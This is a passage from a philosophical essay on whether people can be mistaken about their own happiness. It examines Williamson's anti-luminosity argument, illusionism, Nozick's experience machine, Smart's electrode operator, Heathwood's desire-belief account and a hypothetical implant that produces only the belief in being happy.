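In *Unknown pleasures*, Bramble (2019) quotes one of Haybron's cases. A person has lived with a whining refrigerator for so long that she no longer notices it. When the compressor stops, she notices the welcome silence, then a headache, and realises that the noise had been spoiling her experience all along. If that is right, she had an unpleasant experience without believing that she did, and self-intimation is false.

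The philosopher Fred Feldman denies that she had any unpleasant experience before the noise stopped. The refrigerator made her eardrums vibrate and perhaps affected her auditory nerves, but he thinks she didn't experience the sound. He argues that if she had been wholly unaware of a sensation, she couldn't have noticed any change when it ended. Chris Heathwood agrees on this point but concludes that she must have been weakly aware of the noise.

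Bramble replies to Heathwood that we sometimes first become aware of a sensation as it ends, as when you walk into a café and notice that your favourite song is fading out. The analogy isn't quite right, because you do hear the last few bars. Bramble's better reply is that the person may notice only her relief and infer from it that something unpleasant came before. But then her evidence is indirect, and Feldman could say that her relief came from the easing of bodily strain she hadn't felt.

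Heathwood's account doesn't save self-intimation, though. He says the person did not believe, at least not confidently, that she was having the sensation before the noise stopped, and would not have come to believe it even if she had considered the question. If he is right, even Chisholm's weaker version, which covers only people who reflect on their state, is false. I doubt his claim is true of most refrigerator noise, since people usually hear it when somebody mentions it.

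Eric Schwitzgebel, a critic of naive introspection, describes a case in which attention doesn't help. His wife remarks that he seems angry about being stuck with the dishes again. In the passage Bramble quotes, he says he sincerely tries to find out whether he is angry, and finds no anger. He adds that he is usually wrong in such situations, because his wife reads his face better than he introspects. He believes the anger is there in his experience and that he would find it if he knew better how to look.

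His wife has good evidence that he is angry, but weaker evidence about how he feels. A man can have a tight jaw and bang the plates without feeling angry. Some experiments suggest that people can have emotional reactions they don't feel. According to Nautilus' *You Can Have Emotions You Don't Feel*, people shown happy faces rated a new drink more highly and drank more of it than others did, although they noticed no change in their mood. Schwitzgebel anticipates this reply and asks whether *every* mistake about our emotions can be about an emotion we don't feel. That would be surprising, but his own case can't rule it out.

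These examples also count against infallibility. Haybron observes that people may discover they are stressed or anxious only from the physical symptoms. Suppose a woman believes she is happy until her doctor asks about her racing heart, and she realises she has been tense for months. If happiness is the balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience, and the tension made her experience more unpleasant than pleasant, her belief was false.

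Skidelsky argues that people can make a different kind of mistake about their own happiness. He treats happiness as an emotion, and emotions usually involve a lasting tendency to feel and act in certain ways. In Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*, Olga's fiancé Lensky dies, and she feels acutely unhappy but soon recovers. Skidelsky gives her an imaginary sister who also loves Lensky and will grieve for years. A week after his death, both have had the same share of happy and unhappy feelings, yet we would call only the sister deeply unhappy. Olga might also report deep unhappiness on a questionnaire, because she can't feel how soon she will recover.

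Skidelsky also describes a man on a positive-thinking course who repeats that he is getting better every day until he says it spontaneously. The man scores himself 8 out of 10 for happiness, but in sober moments he admits that his life isn't improving. Skidelsky thinks it plausible that he isn't really happy, because happiness is normally happiness *about* something and this man doesn't believe in what he is happy about. A hedonist would reply that the man is happy if he feels cheerful, whatever he believes in sober moments. Both examples concern happiness in a broader sense than present feeling, and Skidelsky accepts that nobody in pain can doubt that they are in pain.

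### A day on which happiness fades

In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson calls a condition *luminous* if, whenever you are in it, you are in a position to know that you are. He argues that hardly any conditions are luminous, and his argument doesn't depend on inattention, bad memory or self-deception. *Anti-luminosity*, a paper critical of the argument, explains that his original example was feeling cold. Happiness works as an example too.

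Suppose that a woman's feelings stand at 8 out of 10 at eight in the morning and fall steadily to 2 by eight in the evening. Let "happy" mean having a score of at least 5. Her feelings fall by about 0.00014 of a point each second, which is far too little for her to notice. She thinks about whether she is happy all day long, so whenever she is in a position to know that she is happy, she does know it. The argument has four premises:

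1. At 8 a.m. she is happy.
2. At 8 p.m. she is not happy.
3. Whenever she is happy, she knows that she is.
4. Whenever she knows that she is happy, she is still happy one second later.

By premises 1 and 3, she knows at 8 a.m. that she is happy. By premise 4, she is therefore happy one second later, and by premise 3 she knows it then too. Repeating these steps for all 43,200 seconds of the day implies that she is happy at 8 p.m., which contradicts premise 2, so at least one premise must be false. The first two merely describe the day, so if premise 4 is true, premise 3 is false.

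Premise 4 rests on the idea that knowledge requires a margin for error, because a belief that could easily have been false isn't knowledge. At 2 p.m. her score is exactly 5, so she is happy, but one second later she isn't. Her feelings have barely changed, and she is presumably almost as confident that she is happy. If her confidence is misplaced at the later moment, it was largely luck that it was right at 2 p.m., so she was happy then but didn't know it.

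The argument resembles the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else. But that paradox depends on the vagueness of "heap". Here, "happy" has an exact boundary by stipulation, and she still can't tell which side of it she is on.

If the argument works, it refutes the stronger form of self-intimation, on which a happy person *knows* that she is happy. It refutes this even for people who reflect, since the woman reflects all day. It doesn't refute infallibility, because her belief at 2 p.m. may be true without being knowledge, or the weaker form of self-intimation, which requires only belief. It also doesn't show that anyone makes large mistakes about her feelings. At 9 a.m., with a score of 7.5, the woman may well know that she is happy. The friend's purchase left a four-point gap between a woman's feelings and her belief, which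 is very different from a score a fraction of a point below 5.

### Does she still believe it one second later?

Many critics reject premise 4. In *Luminosity Regained*, Berker (2008) argues that Williamson must assume that a person's beliefs about a condition could differ radically from the condition itself, even under ideal reflection. Someone who thinks our minds are luminous would never grant this. Suppose the woman's belief follows her feelings so closely that it stops the moment she stops being happy. Then she has no false belief one second after two, and her belief at two was not true by luck.

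Weatherson (2004), in *Luminous Margins*, agrees that safe belief is a plausible requirement for knowledge, but thinks that Williamson uses the wrong form of this requirement and that the right one may be compatible with luminosity. *Luminosity Everywhere* (2006), a post on a philosophy blog, describes an earlier attempt to show that Williamson's argument fails for states that meet a certain infallibility condition, then claims that it fails for every state.

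Williamson's defenders can answer that even if her belief stops abruptly, her confidence probably fades as gradually as her feelings do. One second after two, she is then still almost as confident as before, and that confidence is misplaced. *Are we luminous?* defends his premise against the critics by reworking his own two-part case for it.

This answer seems right about ordinary people, whose confidence doesn't drop at the exact moment their feelings cross a threshold. One can also reject Williamson's derivation without accepting luminosity. *Anti-luminosity* concludes that his argument fails, but offers a separate refutation of the claim that one always knows whether one feels cold. Berker's objection is strongest for someone who thinks that feelings and judgements about them are not wholly separate.

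If a woman believes that she is happy, we can also ask whether she can always tell that she believes it. De Rizzo (2025), in *Luminous, Ergo Bright Beliefs*, argues that even if Williamson's argument shows that we don't always know what we know, it can't simply be extended to belief. So the rules that connect her belief that she is happy to her beliefs about that belief may still hold, even if she can't always tell what she feels.

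### A feeling inside a judgement

Some philosophers think that a judgement about a present feeling can contain the feeling itself, much as a notebook can contain a pressed sprig of lavender rather than just the word "lavender". On this view, when I attend to a toothache and think "I feel like *this*", the ache itself supplies the meaning of "this", so I could not have had that thought without the ache.

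David Chalmers calls the concepts in such thoughts "direct phenomenal concepts". In *Luminosity Guaranteed*, Barz argues that, on one understanding of these concepts, luminosity follows even if we accept Williamson's confidence requirement. If the feeling is part of the judgement, a person can't make the judgement without having the feeling.

Other philosophers hold that I am aware of my ache itself, by *direct acquaintance*, and don't infer it from a sign. On this view, it was a mistake to compare a second look at one's feelings to a second reading of the barometer. I form another judgement when I look again, but it rests on the ache, which is present to me. This would stop the regress at feelings, for a reason that doesn't apply at the next level. A hypnotist could make me believe the words "I am in pain" without any ache, but he couldn't give me the thought that contains the ache without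 giving me the ache.

The cases against introspection are compatible with much of this view. Chase compares a taste with his memory of how it was six years ago. Haybron's refrigerator owner isn't attending to the noise, and Williamson's argument implies ignorance only near a boundary. Schwitzgebel does attend to his feelings and still misses his anger over the dishes, but that anger is mild. None of these cases involves someone attending to a severe toothache, and it would be absurd to tell such a person that he might feel fine.

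Dennett suspects that "I know how it is with me right now" is an empty boast. He quotes Wittgenstein's example of someone who says "But I know how tall I am!" and lays his hand on top of his head to prove it. The man can't be wrong, but he hasn't told anyone his height. In the same way, "I feel like *this*" can't be wrong if the feeling is part of the thought, but it leaves open whether "this" is happiness.

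To conclude that she is happy, a woman has to classify her feeling, and perhaps weigh it against other feelings or compare today with other days. She could make a mistake at any step. A defender of acquaintance can fairly reply that agony and delight are so easy to classify that a mistake is hardly conceivable. But people who wonder whether they are really happy are seldom in agony or ecstasy. Most have both pleasant and unpleasant feelings, and acquaintance with each wouldn't tell them whether they are happy overall. The hypnotist can exploit this by giving someone the general belief "I am very happy", which need not involve any feeling.

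Another way to tie feelings to judgements is to say that the judgement creates the feeling. Dennett compares this to a novelist's authority over his characters: we don't ask how Dostoevsky knows that Raskolnikov has light brown hair. This would make people infallible about their feelings, but Dennett points out that defenders of qualia want an experience to be a fact, not a useful fiction. On Chalmers's view, the man with the toothache can't have the judgement without the ache, but if judgements created feelings, he could cure the ache by judging that he felt fine.

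### If experience only seems to have a felt quality

The hedonist stops the regress at feelings because of how they feel. *Illusionists* about consciousness reject her reason. They hold that phenomenal consciousness, the "something it is like" to smell a rose or have a toothache, only seems to exist. In *The Normative Challenge for Illusionist Views of Consciousness* (2019), François Kammerer asks what this implies for the value we attach to such experiences.

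Illusionists accept that when I jam my finger in a door, something happens in my brain that makes me cry out and want it to stop. But they claim that introspection misrepresents this brain state as having a special felt quality. Kammerer counts Dennett as a prominent defender of this position.

Illusionism doesn't prove the friend right, even though it holds that nobody ever has more than the appearance of a felt pleasure. An illusionist can still distinguish the brain state from the introspective judgement about it. The hypnotist's subject judges that she has pleasant feelings, but lacks the state that normally makes people smile and want more. Feelings and beliefs therefore remain separate levels. The illusionist must still explain why the state should matter more than the judgement, without appealing to how the state feels.

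Kammerer shows the force of that appeal with a man called Piotr, who has a rare disease. Every night he wakes and spends an hour in the most excruciating pain imaginable, unable to move or speak. By morning he has no conscious or unconscious memory of it, and it has left no other trace in his psychology. It seems very clear that this hour is bad for him. It also seems bad because of how it feels, since there is no trauma, frightened memory or outward sign of distress that could make it bad instead. Even an illusionist can agree that it *would* be bad if it happened, just as we can agree that dragons would be frightening.

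Kammerer describes three positions that an illusionist might take:

- Only felt qualities could give anything value. Since there are none, nothing has value.
- Felt qualities would have value if they existed, but other things have value too. Pain can then still be bad, though probably less bad than we thought, and so can torture and factory farming. To avoid this, she would have to suppose that something else always supplies exactly the missing badness, which would be an amazing coincidence.
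- Felt qualities would have no value of their own even if they existed. She must then explain why almost everyone thinks otherwise, and say what does make pain bad.

One answer is that pain is bad because we want it to stop. Kammerer imagines a twin of Piotr with the same brain states but no felt experience. In a purely functional sense, the twin judges that everything is awful and strongly wants it to stop. Kammerer thinks some people would feel a kind of empathy for him, which suggests that something can be bad without a felt quality.

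But the twin has both the desire and the judgement, so we can't tell from the example which of them matters. Suppose he lost the desire, along with everything else that pain does, and kept only the judgement. He would calmly believe that he was in agony but have no impulse to make it stop. Few people would think that he needed a painkiller. An illusionist who agrees has a reason, though not the hedonist's, to stop the regress before it reaches beliefs.

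Kammerer doesn't conclude that illusionism is false. Illusionism would make pain less bad than we thought, which is uncomfortable, but that discomfort is weak evidence about whether experience has a felt quality.

### Differences that nobody detects

Step 4 of the original argument moves from "I would notice no difference" to "it is as good for me". But failing to notice a difference doesn't show that there is none, or that it would be unimportant.

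Dennett gives the best case for denying that there is a difference. Chase can't tell whether the taste or his memory has changed. Physiologists with a complete theory of his brain might not be able to tell either, and Dennett suspects that there is no fact for them to find. This is a much better reason to deny the difference than one person's failure to notice it. But it doesn't apply to the hypnotist's subject, who believes that she is full of pleasant feelings and has none. Other people could see that she never lingers over a meal or laughs at a joke, and they could trace her belief to the hypnotist.

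Whether an undetected difference matters is a separate question. In the morning, Piotr can't tell whether he spent the night in agony or sleeping soundly, and neither can anyone who slept beside him. A night of agony would still have been worse for him. But he would have noticed the pain while it lasted, so someone might still say that a difference in a person's experience matters only if she notices it at some time.

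Suppose Haybron's refrigerator never stops, and a woman spends her whole life within earshot of it, always believing that her home is quiet. If Haybron is right that the noise can spoil an experience unnoticed, her life contains a great deal of unpleasantness that she never knows about, and a hedonist should say that her life is worse for it. If Feldman is right, the noise is never part of her experience, so there is no such unpleasantness. In either case, we would expect her to believe sincerely that nothing bothered her.

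## Thought experiments: four places to stop the regress

The woman who lives beside the noisy refrigerator can't tell us whether the noise makes her life worse, because she doesn't know about it. Philosophers avoid this problem by describing everything about a life, including what the person living it will never discover, and asking people whether they would want that life.

People who consider such cases stop the regress in different places. Some require real friends and real achievements. Others accept an illusion as long as the pleasure is real. Still others require only that the person judge things favourably, or only that the person say they are happy.

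### Circumstances: the experience machine

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, asks whether you would plug into a machine that could give you any experience you liked. Neuropsychologists would stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be making a friend or writing a great novel, while you floated in a tank with electrodes on your head. You would pick two years of experiences from a large library, then come out for ten minutes or ten hours to pick the next two. In the tank, you would think it was all really happening. Other people could plug in too, so nobody would need you to stay outside to look after them.

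He gives three reasons for refusing:

- We want to write the novel or make the friend, and merely seeming to do so isn't enough.
- We care what kind of people we are. After years in the tank, a man would be an "indeterminate blob", and there would be no answer to the question of whether he was brave or kind.
- We want contact with a reality deeper than anything people can make.

Nozick then imagines machines that supply what the experience machine lacks. A transformation machine would turn us into whatever sort of person we wanted to be, and a result machine would produce any result in the world that we would have produced. He still finds both disturbing because they would live our lives for us.

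Nozick reverses the substitution step. That step takes things away one at a time, on the ground that you couldn't tell, while Nozick gives things back one at a time and asks whether you now have everything you want. You answer him from outside the tank, which matters for step 3 of the original argument, that I would notice no difference. This is true of the person in the tank, but the person deciding whether to get in knows exactly what the difference is.

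In 1989, Nozick returned to the subject with a case that needs no machine. Few of us would want our children to have a life of great satisfaction that depended on deceptions they would never detect. Their friends would only pretend to admire their work, their partners would have secret affairs, and their own children would secretly detest them. A man in this position takes pleasure in his marriage because he thinks his wife is faithful. But he wants her to be faithful, and his belief is only a way of keeping track of whether she is, not a lesser version of what he wants.

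How much the machine takes away depends on details that the 1974 version leaves open. Nozick later considers a machine that gives everyone the same illusion, so that you would share it with the people you care about. He finds it less objectionable, but still objectionable. One defence of contact with reality instead imagines a worse machine, in which a physicist is alone in a simulated world, trying to work out its laws. She has many moments of joy and apparent insight, but the machine feeds her data that are false even about the simulation and makes her overlook basic errors in her reasoning. Her mistake is more serious than a mistake about how many socks she owns, because her whole aim is to find out how the world works.

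The same defence involves only the modest claim that a person may reasonably care about contact with reality for its own sake. If you want to know the history of Rome, and someone offers you a more entertaining false history with a button that will make you believe it, you can decline just because you want to know what happened. You can also care about pleasure and prefer the machine to a long prison sentence. In surveys, people's answers depend a good deal on what they would be giving up. Nozick asked whether life on the machine would be the very best life, not whether it would be better than torture.

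### The joy of discovery in a pill

Someone who doesn't stop the regress at feelings can still value them. In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Yudkowsky (2007) recalls the futurist Greg Stock predicting that pills simulating the joy of scientific discovery would be so much fun that real research couldn't compete. Yudkowsky replied that he would make sure never to take them. But he thinks a screensaver producing beautiful pictures has no value if nobody ever sees them. In his view, a scientific discovery has its full value only if somebody really makes it and takes joy in it.

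Yudkowsky accepts that people tend to do what makes them happy, but denies that happiness must be their only reason. If he takes an ibuprofen for a headache while writing, he may value the relief for its own sake and also because it lets him get on with his work. To reduce all value to happiness, one would have to show that happiness is the only thing that counts in every decision, not just that it plays a part, or even the largest part.

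One reader objected that Yudkowsky had stopped asking questions too early. If he values discovery and other people don't, the reader suggested, valuing it must make him happy, so happiness is the final reason. But the reader also compared stopping at happiness to writing "QED" at the end of a proof, as a matter of convention. If "happiness" just means whatever a person's final reason is, then a man who gives up every pleasure to learn an unwelcome truth is pursuing happiness by definition, and we still don't know whether he would be better off in the tank.

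Another reader doubted that the pill would work, because your "mental tongue" would feel around for the accomplishment and find nothing. This is a good point, because joy at having discovered something seems to include the belief that you have discovered it. The pill might therefore have to produce a false belief as well as a good feeling.

If we stop at circumstances, we have to explain how something can be bad for a person when it never affects her experience. *In Defense of Happiness* (Silverstein, 2000) quotes the philosopher D. W. Haslett, who asks for a reason and complains that people who deal in "fantastic fictions" never give one. Nozick answers that contact with reality is valuable in itself and that we want it for this reason. That would presumably not satisfy Haslett, but hedonists give the same kind of answer when asked why pleasure is good.

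### Feelings: accepting the machine

Hedonists think that life on the machine would be better for you, provided that it was more pleasant. Most of them need some explanation of why so many people recoil from it. *What we learn from the experience machine* (2011) compares Nozick's four paragraphs to a Rorschach test, since different readers find different arguments in them. Silverstein finds this one:

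1. We care about things other than how our lives feel from the inside.
2. So how our lives feel from the inside is not all that matters.
3. So happiness is not the only thing that makes a life go well for the person who lives it.

He accepts the first line but thinks the argument uses "matters" in two senses. Whether it rains today can matter to me, in the sense that I have hopes about the weather, but it doesn't follow that rain is part of my well-being. The second line follows from the first if "matters" means "is something we care about", and the third follows from the second if "matters" means "makes our lives go better". The argument therefore needs a further premise connecting what we want with what is good for us.

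People often get what they want and are worse off for it, so the premise that getting what we want is good for us needs narrowing. Perhaps it should cover only things that nearly everyone wants for their own sake. Silverstein replies by imagining a world in which tobacco companies have added a chemical to cigarettes that makes people want only to smoke. They don't enjoy smoking, and they refuse a cure. Nearly everyone there wants to smoke for its own sake, yet it is hard to believe that smoking is the only thing that makes their lives go well.

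This shows that such desires can mislead us, but it doesn't show that the desire for real friends does. The smokers get nothing from a cigarette except the wish for another, and a chemical causes that wish. A man who wants his wife to be faithful can say what he values about her, and he can still want her to be faithful after thinking hard about whether he should.

Silverstein also suggests that we may be confusing different kinds of value. A life can be morally good, beautiful, or a fine example of human abilities without being good *for* the person who lives it. Nozick rules out moral worries by letting everyone plug in, but the other two kinds of value are harder to set aside. Perhaps we see that a person in a tank has an unattractive and undeveloped life and wrongly conclude that it is bad for her. The philosopher James Griffin denies making this mistake, saying he wants contact with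 reality because it would make his life better for him, not nobler. Silverstein is right that Griffin gives no argument, but Silverstein has not shown that Griffin is confused about his own reasons.

In his last defence, he follows the philosophers Richard Brandt and Peter Railton in arguing that we learn to want whatever has made us happy. A student takes up philosophy because she enjoys it, comes to want it for its own sake, and would carry on for some time after the enjoyment stopped. People who aim only at their own happiness usually fail to get it, so experience teaches us to aim at other things, such as friendship. It also teaches us to hate being deceived, because deception nearly always ends in suffering. We then misapply this lesson to a machine whose deceptions would never end in suffering.

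If this psychology is correct, the hedonist can explain the recoil without treating it as evidence against hedonism. But Silverstein draws a stronger conclusion, that hedonism best explains why all our desires can be traced to happiness. This doesn't follow. We could equally say that pleasure exists because it led our ancestors to eat and have children, but few people would infer that having children is the only thing that makes a life go well. How we came to want something, whether friendship or pleasure, is a different question from what makes it good.

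### Smart's electrode operator

The experience machine gives its users a whole imaginary world. J. J. C. Smart had already described a simpler case, based on experiments with rats, in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). A bald man of the future has several electrodes in his skull, one for the pleasure of sex, one for eating, one for drinking and so on. He works a few hours a week and spends the rest of his time at a switch.

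Some objections to this life concern its effects. The man might neglect everything else, and if everybody lived this way, the human race might die out. Smart removes these objections by supposing that the man does his full share of work, comes home to a few contented hours at the switch and suffers no bad after-effects. A pure hedonist would have to call a society of such people a complete success. Smart says one can't help wanting to reply that men were made for higher things, even though one knows they weren't made for anything.

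Smart has no doubt that the operator is contented and enjoying himself. He thinks we hesitate to call the operator happy because we are not contented now at the prospect of becoming operators, even though we would be contented once we were. In ordinary life, too, how we feel about a prospect often differs from how we feel once it arrives. Halfway up a mountain in a creaking cable car, Smart fervently wished he had never got in. He had known when he bought the ticket that he would feel this way, but he would still have been annoyed if someone had refused to sell him one.

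He concludes that "happy" is mainly descriptive but partly evaluative. If I call a man happy, I imply that he is fairly contented and enjoys himself much of the time. I also express approval, since I must be contented at the prospect of his being in that state and of being in it myself if I had the chance. Two people can therefore agree about everything the operator feels and believes and still disagree about whether he is happy, because only one of them would like to be in his place.

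This explains why arguments about wireheads go on for so long, but some answers are still wrong. Smart thinks it would be absurd to call a man happy if he was in pain or hardly ever enjoyed himself, however much we approved of his life. So the hypnotist's subject, who believes she is happy but has no pleasant feelings, isn't happy by Smart's standard, even though she approves of her own condition.

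Smart is largely sympathetic to hedonism. He imagines a universe with only one conscious being, who falsely believes that others exist and are in terrible torment, and who is delighted by this. Smart prefers that universe to one in which the same being is distressed by the imagined torments, because the deluded sadist is happy and has nobody to harm. He suspects that we feel disgust only because real sadists nearly always do harm. But he is uneasy about valuing only contentment. If a contented sheep is as good as a contented philosopher, then perhaps a contented fish is as good as the sheep, and a contented beetle as good as the fish. "Where shall we stop?" he asks. Since even a stone has no unsatisfied desires, he suggests that pleasure requires satisfied desires as well as the absence of unsatisfied ones. This excludes the stone, but it may not rank the philosopher above a dog, since he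 admits that a dog may want to find rats as intensely as a philosopher wants to understand the universe.

### Asking for a reason

In a long online discussion in 2011, someone who could find nothing wrong with wireheading asked others to explain their objections. The questioner had collected arguments against it and found none plausible. They compared talk of "valuing" anything except pleasant feelings to talk of feeling the presence of the Holy Ghost, and asked how people knew it wasn't indigestion. If the questioner wanted something and felt no reward on getting it, they would conclude that they had been wrong to expect a reward, not that the thing was valuable for its own sake.

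Some people replied that they just didn't want to be wireheads and weren't making a mistake. One compared wireheading to death, because a wirehead walks into a room, never comes out and has no further effect on the world. Others asked in return why anyone should care about reward, and how a wirehead would know that he was really being rewarded. Somebody replaced "wireheading" with "torture" in the original question and asked for a good argument that torture would be bad. That would have been no easier for the questioner to answer without eventually saying that pain is just bad.

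The most useful reply distinguished between kinds of pleasure. When you enjoy the taste of good food, "the semblance of pleasure is pleasure", so an electrode that produces the same enjoyment leaves nothing out. But people also take pleasure in their knowledge, charm and athletic ability. A thorough wireheading operation would make you delight in these even if you had none of them, and feeling that you have them is not the same as having them. The reply therefore agrees with the hedonist about pleasures like taste, and with Nozick about cases like the deceived husband.

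The semblance of pleasure is pleasure if "semblance" means a feeling just like the usual one. But the word can also mean the *belief* that you feel pleasure, and the hypnotist's subject has that belief without the pleasure.

Another participant thought that people reject wireheading because the conscious mind wants to stay in control. The questioner hadn't expected this explanation and didn't care about control. Because of experience with meditation and similar states, the questioner saw wireheading as freedom from suffering, while the other participant saw it as a dictatorship. This difference explained part of their disagreement but didn't show who was right.

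### If pleasure is partly belief

Hedonists usually disagree with people who think that well-being consists in getting what you want. Heathwood (2006), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, argues that the best versions of these two views are the same.

Heathwood starts from desire. The philosopher Derek Parfit describes meeting a stranger who has an apparently fatal disease. Parfit strongly wants the stranger to recover, and later, without Parfit's knowledge, the stranger does. It seems wrong to say that this makes Parfit's life go better. Heathwood concludes that a satisfied desire benefits you only if you are aware that it is satisfied. He then drops the requirement that the desire be satisfied, so you benefit when you want something for its own sake and *believe* that you have it.

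Heathwood doesn't think that pleasure is a single sensation, since someone who wants peace and quiet may enjoy it without any special tingle. He thinks that taking pleasure in something is an attitude. On his definition, you are pleased that something is so if you want it for its own sake and, at the same time, believe that it is so. The belief can be false, as when Al Gore was briefly delighted at having won an election that he hadn't won. Heathwood once wanted a sugary cereal that he had loved as a child and hated it when he got it, but he says that this fits the definition because he stopped wanting it at the first mouthful. If the definition is right, a hedonist who counts pleasures of this kind and a desire theorist who counts believed satisfactions are counting the same things.

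Suppose a woman wants her friends to like her, with a strength of 8, and wants her book to be good, with a strength of 5. She believes she has both. She also wants to live by the sea, with a strength of 3, and knows she doesn't. Her well-being is 8 + 5 − 3 = 10, and it stays at 10 even if her friends secretly despise her. Heathwood accepts such results. He thinks a deceived life can be high in well-being but low in dignity or achievement. For anyone who disagrees, he offers a version in which a satisfaction is worth more if the belief is true. If a false belief halved the value of a satisfaction, the woman with false friends would have a well-being of 4 + 5 − 3 = 6. But this version no longer stops the regress at feelings, because two people with the same experiences could have different levels of well-being.

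Heathwood's definition also implies, though he doesn't say so, that believing you are happy can make you happy. Suppose a woman wants to be happy for its own sake and believes that she is. By his definition, she is pleased that she is happy, so the belief has brought her some pleasure. Say her desire to be happy has a strength of 4, her other satisfactions and frustrations add up to −10, and being happy means having a total above zero. While she believes she is unhappy, her total is −14. If a hypnotist convinces her that she is happy, it rises to −6, so she is better off but still unhappy, which makes her new belief false. If her other satisfactions and frustrations had added up to −3, her total would have risen from −7 to +1, which would have made the belief true.

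This helps the friend who bought the woman a belief, because on Heathwood's account he did give her something, provided that she wanted to be happy for its own sake. It is also a problem for a hedonist who wants to stop the regress by saying that pleasure feels a certain way and belief doesn't. If a pleasure consists of a desire and a belief, it need not feel like anything either.

### Belief: a favourable judgement

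People who think that life satisfaction is what makes a life go well stop the regress at the woman's judgement of her own life. They argue, reasonably, that because it is her life, her standards should decide whether it is going well, not those of a philosopher who thinks she ought to have more pleasure or more contact with deep reality. The problem is that a judgement produced by the hypnotist then seems as good as any other, even if the woman can no longer remember what her standards were.

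L. W. Sumner, in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), avoids this result by requiring that a person's satisfaction with her life be informed and autonomous. It is informed if it doesn't depend on her ignorance of facts that would change her mind. It is autonomous if it rests on her own standards, and not on standards that a manipulator gave her or that she formed because a hard life taught her to expect almost nothing. A woman who is satisfied with her marriage only because she doesn't know about her husband's affairs fails the first requirement, and the hypnotist's subject fails the second.

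With these requirements, Sumner no longer stops at the judgement alone. Whether a woman's satisfaction is informed depends on her circumstances, such as whether her husband has been having affairs. Sumner would probably not object to this, since according to Silverstein he complains that hedonistic theories are "too interior and solipsistic". But he gives circumstances a different role than Nozick does. For Sumner, a fact matters if knowing it would change the woman's own view of her life. If she wouldn't care about the affairs, they don't count against her well-being. Someone who would happily stay in the tank after learning the truth may be doing well there, if nobody has tampered with her standards. Nozick would say that she is missing something important whether or not she wants it.

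The two requirements also keep the regress from starting again. A hypnotist could convince a woman that her satisfaction was informed and autonomous, but her conviction wouldn't make it so. Someone who relies on "she would never know the difference" will say that the conviction is just as good. Sumner has to reject that principle, so he can't use it to explain why feelings or facts don't matter in their own right. He needs the other reason, that it is her life and her standards should decide.

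### Report: taking her word for it

People say that if someone tells you she is happy, that settles it, though hardly anyone thinks that ticking a box on a form is what makes a life go well. Steven Cahn and Christine Vitrano come close to this view in *Happiness and Ignorance*, on the American Philosophical Association's blog. They tell the true story of an assistant professor they call Eve, who loves her job. The head of her department praises her and gives her so much committee work that she publishes only a couple of articles. When she comes up for tenure, the head doesn't support her, and she loses her job.

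The philosopher Richard Kraut holds that a person is living happily only if she attains, or comes close to attaining, the important things she values. Cahn and Vitrano think this commits him to saying that Eve was never happy there. They reply that she was delighted, and that later events can't change how she felt at the time. They imagine her complaining to the dean, who tells her that she only thinks she is unhappy. They consider this reply exceptionally foolish, because if Eve sincerely says she is unhappy, then she is.

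They are persuasive about Eve, but she was mistaken about her prospects, not her feelings. Her story shows that a person can be happy, in the sense of a state of mind, while she is wrong about her circumstances. It leaves open whether she can also be wrong about the state of mind itself. The dean's remark is foolish because he has no reason to doubt her and a strong motive to. A doctor who asks a cheerful patient about her racing heart isn't foolish in the same way, because the racing heart is a reason for doubt.

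The word "sincerely" also changes where the regress stops. A sincere report expresses what the speaker believes, so Cahn and Vitrano would not count a top rating given only for a bribe. They therefore stop at belief, or at feeling, since they also say that happiness is genuine if it is "sincerely felt". The view about reports then leaves only the rule that we should normally take people's word about their own happiness. This is a good rule because it stops deans and governments from telling people how they feel. But it treats reports as evidence of happiness, so it gives a benefactor no reason to think that paying for better answers helps anyone.

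### A machine that produces only the belief

In an invented variation on Nozick's machine, an implant makes a woman firmly believe, for the rest of her life, that she is very happy. It leaves her job, health and friends as they are but takes away all her pleasant feelings. She doesn't miss them, because whenever she considers how she feels, she concludes that she feels wonderful. Without the implant, she would have a fair amount of pleasure and would believe, correctly, that she was fairly happy. Like a customer of the 1989 experience machine, she will forget having chosen the implant.

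The table shows who should see each offer as an improvement, assuming that each person cares about only one level and that life on the experience machine is more pleasant than ordinary life.

| Where the person stops | Experience machine | Belief machine | A fee for ticking "very happy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumstances | no | no | no |
| Feelings | yes | no | no |
| Belief | yes | yes | no |
| Report | yes | yes | yes |

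The hedonist accepts Nozick's machine but refuses this one. She wouldn't notice anything missing, so that can't be her reason for refusing. If someone asked her years later whether she was happy, she would sincerely say yes. She refuses because she knows now that this answer would be false.

This gives Nozick part of his premise. The hedonist has admitted that a difference she will never detect can matter a great deal, so she can no longer argue that she should enter the tank because she would never know. The same argument would give her a reason to accept the implant. But Nozick's premise was that something matters *besides experience*, and her refusal doesn't show this, since she refuses the implant because it would make her experience worse. She can consistently say that undetected differences in how she feels matter and that her friends' secret contempt doesn't.

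Her best reply to Nozick is therefore that the value of pleasure lies in the feeling itself. A belief that she feels pleasure is only a sign of that feeling, and the tank, unlike the implant, produces the feeling. *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts* grounds this reply in observation by claiming that we are directly acquainted with the goodness of pleasure and the badness of pain, much as we are with the feelings themselves. We have no such acquaintance with the goodness of merely believing that we are happy.

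This seems a good reason to stop the regress before it reaches beliefs, but a weaker reason not to go back to circumstances. If I find by introspection that pleasure is good, I still haven't learned that nothing else is. A friend's loyalty isn't in my mind, so I wouldn't expect to find its value by looking there. Nozick can also make the same kind of reply, that the value of friendship lies in the friendship itself and pleasant feelings about one's friends are only a sign of it.

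The implant causes more trouble for Silverstein's defence of the tank. He explains our recoil from the tank as a habit learned in a world where deception leads to suffering. A defender of the implant could explain the hedonist's recoil from it in the same way. In ordinary life, people who wrongly believe they are happy tend to stay in bad jobs and marriages and suffer for it, so we have learned to dislike the idea of being wrong about our own happiness. On this account, the hedonist is applying that lesson to an implant that will never let her down. If the explanation discredits Nozick's reaction to the tank, it is hard to see why it doesn't discredit hers to the implant. She therefore needs a positive argument for the value of felt pleasure, such as the appeal to acquaintance.

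Some judgements about a feeling contain the feeling itself, but this does not make the implant impossible, because the implant produces only the general belief "I am very happy", which need not contain a feeling. Heathwood's definition raises a different problem. If the woman wants to be happy for its own sake, believing that she is happy already pleases her, so no implant could give her the belief without giving her any pleasure. On his account, whether she should refuse depends on whether this one pleasure outweighs those she would lose.

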